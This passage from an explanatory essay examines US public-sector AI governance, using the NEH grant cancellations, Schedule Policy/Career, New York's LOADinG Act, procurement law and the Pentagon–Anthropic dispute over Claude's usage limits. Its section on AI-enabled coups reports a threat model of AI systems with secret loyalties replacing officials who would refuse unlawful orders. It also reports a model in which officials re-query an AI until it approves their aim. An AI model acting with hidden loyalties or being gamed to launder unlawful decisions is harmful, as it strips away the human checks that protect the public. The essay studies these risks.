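- **Refusal of unlawful orders.** Managers may not punish an official for refusing an order that would require breaking a law, rule or regulation.

For civilian staff, the protection for refusing unlawful orders works more like a right than the duty people often describe. Using it is risky because an official who wrongly thinks an order is illegal may be disciplined for disobeying it.

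NEH staff had few good opportunities to use these protections. Rating grants by subject was probably a lawful task, even though DOGE later used the ratings unlawfully. Staff would have had a clearer case for refusing to send the termination letters, but DOGE sent them itself. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE generally moved fast to stop government employees "dragging their feet". He evidently saw career staff as a possible brake, and he and Fox needed very little from them.

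The formal channels were also too slow. A whistleblower complaint or an appeal usually takes months, but only three weeks passed between the first meeting and the letters. Trump had also removed the head of the Office of Special Counsel, and the Board had too few members to decide appeals from that spring until October.

McDonald was in the best position to refuse, because the letters needed his name to look lawful and he could have withheld it. But he also had the least job security, because the president can replace an acting agency head at any time. Fox more or less reminded him of this by asking to be told if he was "no longer interested".

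Staff did help in another way, by providing evidence of who had cancelled the grants. The agency's chief information officer wrote to one recipient that DOGE had cancelled the award and that staff like him had not realised it was happening. The director of research programmes wrote that it "was not an agency decision". McMahon relied on both messages in finding that DOGE had made the decisions. Someone who could be dismissed without a reason might have sent a vaguer reply. As with the written legal advice on Robodebt, job protection may have done more to preserve evidence than to prevent harm.

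### Schedule Policy/Career

An order President Trump signed in June 2026 made some federal officials much easier to dismiss. It covers Schedule Policy/Career, a job category for career staff whose work influences policy. Trump created a similar category, Schedule F, in October 2020. President Biden abolished it three months later, and Trump revived it under the new name on his first day back in office. Law360's *Trump Signs Order Stripping 'Policy' Employee Protections* describes the June order as the culmination of the project Trump began in his first term.

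The category combines two provisions of federal law. One lets the president exempt jobs from the normal competitive hiring system. The other denies people the right to challenge their dismissal if their jobs have a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". Earlier administrations generally took those words to mean political appointees, who leave with the president, but the Trump administration applies them to career officials who stay.

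The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, published the final rule in February 2026. The agency had received more than 40,000 comments, about 94% of them opposed. As in Arkansas, notice-and-comment rulemaking let critics object but did not change the main result.

Trump's June order, not the rule itself, moved nearly 8,000 posts, well under 1% of the federal civilian workforce. Agencies had one week to reclassify the jobs (Wagner, 2026, *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*). They include posts at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments (Wagner, 2026, *Trump strips civil-service protections from thousands of feds*).

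It is unclear how many of these people oversee AI. When more than 50 Democratic lawmakers asked for details in July, the administration had published little about the order's scope, according to Wagner (2026), in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*. Officials who write an agency's AI policy, or accept the risks of a high-impact system on its behalf, could plausibly qualify as influencing policy. So could people who choose grants, since the personnel office's 2025 guidance listed discretion over grants as a sign of a policy-influencing job.

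Unions and other groups have challenged the schedule in court. They dispute the government's reading of "policy-making" and argue that officials who have already earned job security cannot lose it through reclassification. No court seems to have struck the schedule down by early December 2026, so it remains in force.

A separate argument could matter far more. The administration has dismissed some officials by citing only Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power. If that is enough, the president can dismiss career officials without first moving them to a new schedule. Judge Jesse Furman rejected this argument in October 2026, saying that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). Appeals courts normally leave cases to panels of three judges, but the full appeals court that reviews most of the Board's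 decisions has agreed to hear a case on such dismissals (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*).

### The case for easier dismissal

Supporters argue that voters choose a president to change policy, and that unelected officials should not be able to slow those changes. This argument deserves some weight in the NEH case. McMahon accepted that a new administration may prefer to fund different kinds of research in future. If staff had stalled on a lawful plan to do that, they would have been obstructing an elected government, even if they had good judgment about which research to fund.

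The second argument for Schedule Policy/Career is about poor performance. Trump's January 2025 order cited a survey in which only 41% of federal supervisors were confident that they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and 26% for poor performance. The difficulty of removing people is a real problem, but the schedule seems poorly suited to solving it. A survey of managers' confidence does not show how many bad employees keep their jobs. The schedule also selects people by their influence on policy, so it removes protection from excellent policy advisers and leaves lazy clerks fully protected.

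The government also says that it will still hire these officials on merit, and that the rule forbids loyalty tests and dismissals for political reasons. These protections depend on enforcement, but the officials cannot appeal to the Board. An official who suspects a political motive can only complain to her own agency, where the investigators may work for the same agency head as the managers she accuses.

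In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), the political scientist David Lewis found that federal programmes under career managers received higher performance scores than those under political appointees. Officials in the new schedule are not appointees, however, and most will presumably have the same experience as before. The more likely harm is that they will keep quiet about problems. This could be serious for AI, because someone who knows that a model is failing often has to tell a superior who has publicly promised that it will save money.

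Only eight thousand posts are on the list, so the direct effect on AI oversight may be small. But the president can add posts with another order, and officials not on the list may already be wondering whether they will be next.

### New York's limit on replacing staff with AI

Protection against dismissal does little for employees if the agency has automated their jobs. New York State addressed this with the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024. The act bars state bodies from using AI in ways that cause current employees to lose their jobs, reduce their hours or pay, or override their union contracts. Legislators amended the act in early 2025. The state must also keep an inventory of its AI systems.

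There seem to be no public figures on how many jobs the act has protected or how many AI projects it has stopped. Its effect would be hard to see, because a manager who drops a plan after talking to a lawyer may leave no record. A fair test would compare staffing and automation in similar offices in New York and in states without such a law.

The act could protect the jobs of people who can notice a system's mistakes. It could also preserve work that software does better, leaving the public with higher costs or longer waits. And it guarantees nothing about what the remaining staff do, so an agency could keep every caseworker on the payroll and have them approve whatever the system recommends.

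A federal version would not have saved the humanities grants, because no one at the NEH lost their job to ChatGPT. Fox used it for one large decision in place of the judgment of people who still worked there.

### When fewer people have to agree

In their report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about a much more extreme version of this. They note that nobody can seize or hold a country alone. A leader who gives unlawful orders needs soldiers to use force and officials to keep the state running. Some of these people may refuse, stall or tell the press, and a leader who expects this may never give the order. If AI systems could do the same work, the leader would need to persuade fewer people.

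The danger then depends on whom the AI systems obey. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe systems openly loyal to a leader, systems with built-in secret loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful AI. They want developers and governments to agree that AI systems will follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and to have outsiders check compliance.

The grants case fits part of this argument. Panels of scholars, programme staff, a Council of 26 citizens and a chair had taken part in awarding the grants, but two people using a chatbot were able to cancel them once the acting chair gave in. ChatGPT produced a reason why a Dutch colonial house was an example of DEI, where a programme officer told to do the same might have asked what the question meant.

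But the human check was lost mainly because DOGE could send the letters itself and McDonald let it use his name, not because of AI. Fox had found many of his targets by keyword before he used ChatGPT, and about 400 grants lost their funding without any DEI label. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI has already replaced officials' cooperation, though it shows that a mass decision may need very little of it.

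The case also shows a difficulty with relying on AI systems to refuse unlawful requests. Fox asked a harmless-looking question about one grant at a time. Nothing in it revealed that he had no legal authority or that he would use a "yes" to cancel the grant, so even a law-abiding model could have answered it. To prevent this, the model would have needed information about how its answers would be used, or the agency would have needed a system that blocked cancellations without the chair's real approval.

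*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) uses a formal model to study what happens when one government builds an AI system with careful procedures and another inherits it. To make AI decisions reviewable and legally defensible, an agency has to specify what counts as an acceptable decision. This makes departures from the law easier to detect, but it also gives later officials a stable target, and they can try different inputs until the system approves what they wanted. A reform that improves oversight at first can therefore make abuse easier later, and a government that depends on the system may find it hard to go back. The paper treats limits on such repeated attempts as a safeguard in their own right.

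This result is theoretical, and the NEH case is almost the opposite of what it describes. DOGE ignored the agency's procedures and recorded its unlawful reason in a spreadsheet column. More careful officials could have asked a chatbot to find a neutral-sounding weakness in each project, such as its cost or small audience, and to rewrite the explanation until the agency's lawyers were satisfied. The claimants would then have faced 1,400 plausible letters, and would have needed the prompts to prove what the officials had really been looking for. The same method would work for other documents that must hold up in court, including the regulations that some agencies now draft with AI.

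## Buying AI models: US procurement law and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A US agency that drafts regulations with AI usually relies on a model trained by a private company. The agency's contract with the company largely determines how much it can learn about the model, and may also limit what it can use the model for. In 2026, a disagreement over such limits led to lawsuits between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

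### Two ways to buy a model

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, has separate procedures for commercial and negotiated purchases. James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform and Stanford student Arvind Salem compare them in *FAR from the APA*, published in Notice & Comment.

Part 12 covers products that companies already sell to the public. The agency researches the market and must buy a suitable commercial product if it finds one. It generally accepts the terms that other customers get. It can ask for more, such as details of the training data, but the company can refuse. Most federal purchases of AI use this route.

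Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation covers negotiated purchases. An agency that wanted a model to summarise public comments could ask bidders to test their systems on 500 old comments, keep audit logs and give notice before changing the model. It would then negotiate over the offers. This takes longer, but the agency can get terms that no commercial customer has.

The preference for commercial products comes from a 1994 law meant to make the government buy more like a business. Like the outsourcing policy behind the states' unemployment systems, it pushes work towards contractors and long predates the AI rules.

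### What the government asks for in contracts

M-25-22, the White House's April 2025 memo on purchasing, directs agencies to bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. It also directs agencies to seek contract terms that let them monitor a system's performance and switch suppliers.

In *Statement for the Record*, Marwick and Chen (2025) told Congress that the administration's guidance on using and buying AI was well suited to protecting the public, partly because it favours a pilot and evaluation period. Goodwin and Salem are more critical. They point out that the guidance binds agencies, not vendors, so its requirements apply to a company only if the agency writes them into the contract, which is difficult when the agency is buying on standard commercial terms.

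Bulk deals, including the $1 offers of 2025, made buying even easier. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government. Such deals save money and spare each agency a separate negotiation. But an agency paying $1 presumably has little bargaining power to get special test data and little reason to spend months evaluating the product.

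In 2026 the government started to demand more of AI suppliers. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". In March GSA proposed a standard clause covering control of data, moving data between suppliers, domestic sourcing and ideological bias in a model's answers. Unlike the White House memos, the clause would bind contractors directly. Technology companies objected that it was vague and threatened their intellectual property. Both measures would give the government more control over the models it buys, but neither seems mainly designed to help an agency find out how often a model is wrong.

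### SweetREX and the duty to give reasons

In the summer of 2025, the Department of Housing and Urban Development received a presentation on SweetREX, a tool for finding regulations to cut. The tool, created by a third-year economics undergraduate, ran mainly on Google's Gemini model. The administration wanted to eliminate half of all federal rules by January 2026. According to Goodwin and Salem, DOGE used SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of the department's regulations, and reportedly to write all the deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Officials presumed its recommendations were correct, and staff had to justify any disagreement in writing.

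Goodwin and Salem think agencies that use models bought under Part 12 in rulemaking will struggle to defend the resulting rules in court. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, an agency may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. A model trained on internet forums may have absorbed racial or sexual stereotypes, and if these influence its recommendation, the agency has relied on them without knowing. The agency and the court would need at least some information about the model's training to check for this, but a Part 12 purchase gives the agency no right to demand it. Goodwin and Salem conclude that an agency generally cannot buy a model under Part 12, use it in rulemaking and still comply with the Administrative Procedure Act, and they recommend using Part 15 for such purchases.

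This conclusion seems too strong, because an agency can often meet its duty by documenting its own review. Suppose SweetREX recommends repealing a record-keeping rule for landlords because it duplicates another rule. An official compares the two rules, checks the statute, estimates the effect on tenants and writes down her reasons. The department then publishes the proposal and answers the comments. A court can judge those reasons without knowing what data Gemini was trained on. Goodwin and Salem themselves note that judges are reluctant to probe officials' minds and instead look at the agency's process.

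Information about training might not help much anyway. Even if the department knew that the data included offensive forum posts, it would not know whether they affected a recommendation about landlords' records. It would probably learn more by giving the tool the same rule several times, changing the wording or the group of tenants affected, and comparing the answers, which it can do with an ordinary commercial subscription.

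A proper review is also feasible. At two hours a section, ten officials could review a thousand sections in about five weeks. But the reported procedure for SweetREX required written reasons only from staff who disagreed with it. Where they agreed, the file might contain little besides the model's explanation, and reasons that lawyers added later could look like a pretext. The humanities grants case shows how damaging the original prompts and spreadsheets can be if they come out in court.

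Documentation works less well when the official sees only what the model has selected. If a model summarises 10,000 public comments and leaves out a serious objection, the official will not know to answer it, and a court could set the rule aside for that reason. Reading a random sample of the original comments would reduce this risk but not remove it. A negotiated contract is most justified when the agency cannot replace the model's output with its own reasons, as with a risk score that determines whom the agency investigates.

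### What vendors say when governments ask

Part 15 lets an agency ask vendors harder questions, but it does not ensure that they have good answers. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied what companies disclose to American state and local governments in *Disclosure or Marketing?*. A group of these governments, the GovAI Coalition, has written a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about a system's purpose, data, performance and oversight. More than 300 public bodies use the FactSheet.

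The researchers collected 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers separately scored each FactSheet on a three-point scale, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, then settled disagreements by discussion.

Vendors were best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 earning the top score. On training data, 22 received the lowest score, ten the middle one and seven presumably the highest. One vendor wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one FactSheets, including some of those 22, contained no performance results, although 18 of the 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance. Other vendors gave a figure, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing, without describing the test. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, which would have let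 buyers compare products.

The interviews help explain these gaps. The coalition publishes many of the completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertisements. Vendors also worry about lawsuits and helping competitors. Some buyers don't want technical detail; one city finance specialist cared only about how a product would solve the problem. The coalition's own reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, not that it is accurate.

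The sample is small and covers only companies that chose to take part, and the researchers volunteered with the coalition while studying it. The federal government has more bargaining power than a city, and a vendor might reveal more in a confidential negotiation. But some vendors build on another company's model and may not know how that company trained it, in which case a contract with the vendor can't supply that information.

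Kuehnert and colleagues think the forms work better as the start of a conversation than as proof of quality. One agency official described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it did not fear a "gotcha". That is a fair point, but the agency needs staff with the time and knowledge to ask follow-up questions. A small trial on the agency's own files would probably be more informative than a longer questionnaire.

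### The two limits on Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could choose and attack targets by itself. The Pentagon accepted these terms when it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

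That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

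Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called the concerns understandable, but said that no other vendor had raised them and that none would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it did not, he would treat it as a danger to national security and declare it a supply-chain risk. He might instead treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

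Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the negotiations, was still sending Amodei contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

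The Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* points out that it went beyond winding down the relationship through the usual channels. It relied on two laws against sabotage of government technology. One, from 2010, covers sensitive defence systems, and the other, from 2018, covers information technology across the government. Each has its own route to court, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

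### Two courts reach opposite results

Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's actions in March, as Parloff recounts on the legal site Lawfare. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand.

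Lin also found no sign of sabotage. The Pentagon's case was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government no longer claimed that it could. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it. Other agencies were discussing or starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company was a saboteur. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor, but not that it could impose these penalties.

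The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case under the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend that designation, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during an active war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform when needed. At the hearing in May, Rao had called the technology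 "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

| | California court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 2010 law on defence systems | 2018 law on federal technology |
| Whose actions can create the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
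| Notice to the company | Needed before the penalty | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

Part of the difference comes from the wording of the laws, since an American company with an inconvenient contract fits more easily under "any person" than under "adversary". But the judges also read the same events differently. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI limits for years without retaliation, and that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. Lin gave more weight to what officials had said, including the complaint in the memo that Anthropic was becoming hostile "through the press".

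Katsas's timeline is a good argument that the contract dispute triggered the designation. But it does not explain why ending the contract would have been insufficient, and the 2018 law requires the Pentagon to find that milder measures are not reasonably available. The two reported incidents are real but fairly weak evidence of uncertainty. One involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the operation, and Amodei then confirmed that the company did not object.

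Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not authorise the designation, so she did not decide the free speech claim. The technology industry association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, criticises the ruling for leaving contractors unsure what might count as a risk (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major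 cases since 2018.

In September, the Pentagon was on course to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, without waiting for the dispute to be resolved, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon does not have to buy from it again.

### Who should set the limits?

The government has a strong democratic argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) supported the government in the appeal. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer says a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Military planners also need to know in advance what their tools will do, and it would be alarming if they had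 to call a company for an exception during a war. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits.

Anthropic can reply that it never sought to run operations. It declined to sell its product for two purposes, told the customer so from the start and offered to leave. Suppliers often know best where a product fails, and a responsible buyer benefits from a warning that a model is not safe for a task. The argument about vetoes does not justify the designation either, because the Pentagon could have avoided any veto by buying from someone else, as it is now doing.

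The word "lawful" also permits a lot where the law sets few limits. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, find it worrying that Anthropic's resolve, rather than a legal safeguard, kept the Pentagon from using Claude for autonomous weapons. This somewhat overstates the gap in the law, because the Constitution and several statutes already restrict surveillance of Americans. But those rules mostly rest on the assumption that watching people takes effort. An agency that lawfully holds millions of records could once read only a few of them, but with a model it can read them all.

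A company's terms are a poor substitute for a statute, because the company can change them when it needs revenue and a competitor can accept the work. On the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. Anthropic's refusal probably created some months of migration work for the Pentagon, but there is no sign that it will stop either use in the long run. The refusal did make the question public, which might not have happened if Anthropic had quietly accepted the new term.

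### Contracts and rulemaking compared

Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, two scholars of technology law, have argued that systems bought from vendors in effect make policy, and Kuehnert and colleagues build on this argument. Designing a system involves choices about values, and an agency that treats the system as an ordinary purchase leaves many of those choices to the vendor.

Suppose an agency buys software that gives benefit claims a fraud score from 0 to 100. Of 100,000 claims, 1,000 are fraudulent. If the agency investigates every claim that scores above 70, it investigates 5,000 and catches 900 frauds. If it investigates only those above 90, it investigates 1,000 and catches 500. The lower threshold catches 400 more frauds but delays payments to 3,600 more honest people. Engineers can't determine which threshold is right, yet the one in use may simply be the vendor's default.

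| | Rulemaking | Buying a system |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | The agency publishes the proposed rule | The agency may publish a request for bids, but seldom the system's settings |
| Participation | Anyone can comment, and the agency must consider the comments | Mostly the agency and the bidders |
| Reasons | The agency explains the rule | The agency explains why it chose the vendor |
| Who can usually sue | People the rule affects | Losing bidders and the contractor |

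The Administrative Procedure Act generally exempts matters relating to public contracts from notice and comment. If an agency uses software to apply a new binding rule to the public, a claimant can still argue that the agency should have gone through notice and comment, but she first has to discover the software setting that applies the rule. Clauses that apply to many contracts can get more scrutiny. GSA published its March proposal, and companies objected in time to influence it, whereas Hegseth required "any lawful use" by memo.

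The Pentagon case illustrates the problem of who can sue. The dispute was partly about the surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic brought the lawsuits, and the courts considered its speech, its right to notice and its business. If Anthropic had accepted the term in February, nobody else would have had an obvious way to challenge it. Outside groups filed briefs in the appeal, but they could do so only because Anthropic had sued.

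Goodwin and Salem also think political appointees can dominate purchasing more easily than rulemaking, which depends heavily on career staff. The SweetREX episode suggests that career staff are becoming less of a check on appointees in rulemaking too, since they had to defend every disagreement with a tool that political leaders favoured.

Purchasing rules are still useful as a brake because they apply before anyone uses the system. Marwick and Chen contrast careful purchasing with GSA's rushed introduction of a chatbot called GSAi, which grew from 150 to 1,500 users within a month and then to 13,000 in a day, and had problems with data security and usefulness. But GSAi was a custom tool, so stricter purchasing rules might not have slowed it. The same limit applies to SweetREX, because once the government has bought a general model, employees can build any number of tools on it without another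 purchase.

Negotiating every AI contract under Part 15 would cause significant delay for little benefit, because most agencies do not need an audit of a spelling checker. An agency could instead reserve negotiated contracts for high-impact systems, and publish settings such as the fraud threshold for public comment before using them. Vendors could keep their code secret, because the public needs to know how many honest people each threshold would wrongly flag, not how the model calculates the score.

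Goodwin and Salem want Congress to bar military contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or to make the Pentagon certify that it does not use AI for them. They base the proposal on Section 889 of a 2019 defence law, which restricted purchases from certain Chinese companies and left agencies to write the detailed rules. Such a law would bind every vendor, so a company that refused the work would not lose it to a less cautious rival. Congress could also reject the limits and authorise some of these uses, which would give the Pentagon the certainty it wanted from Anthropic.
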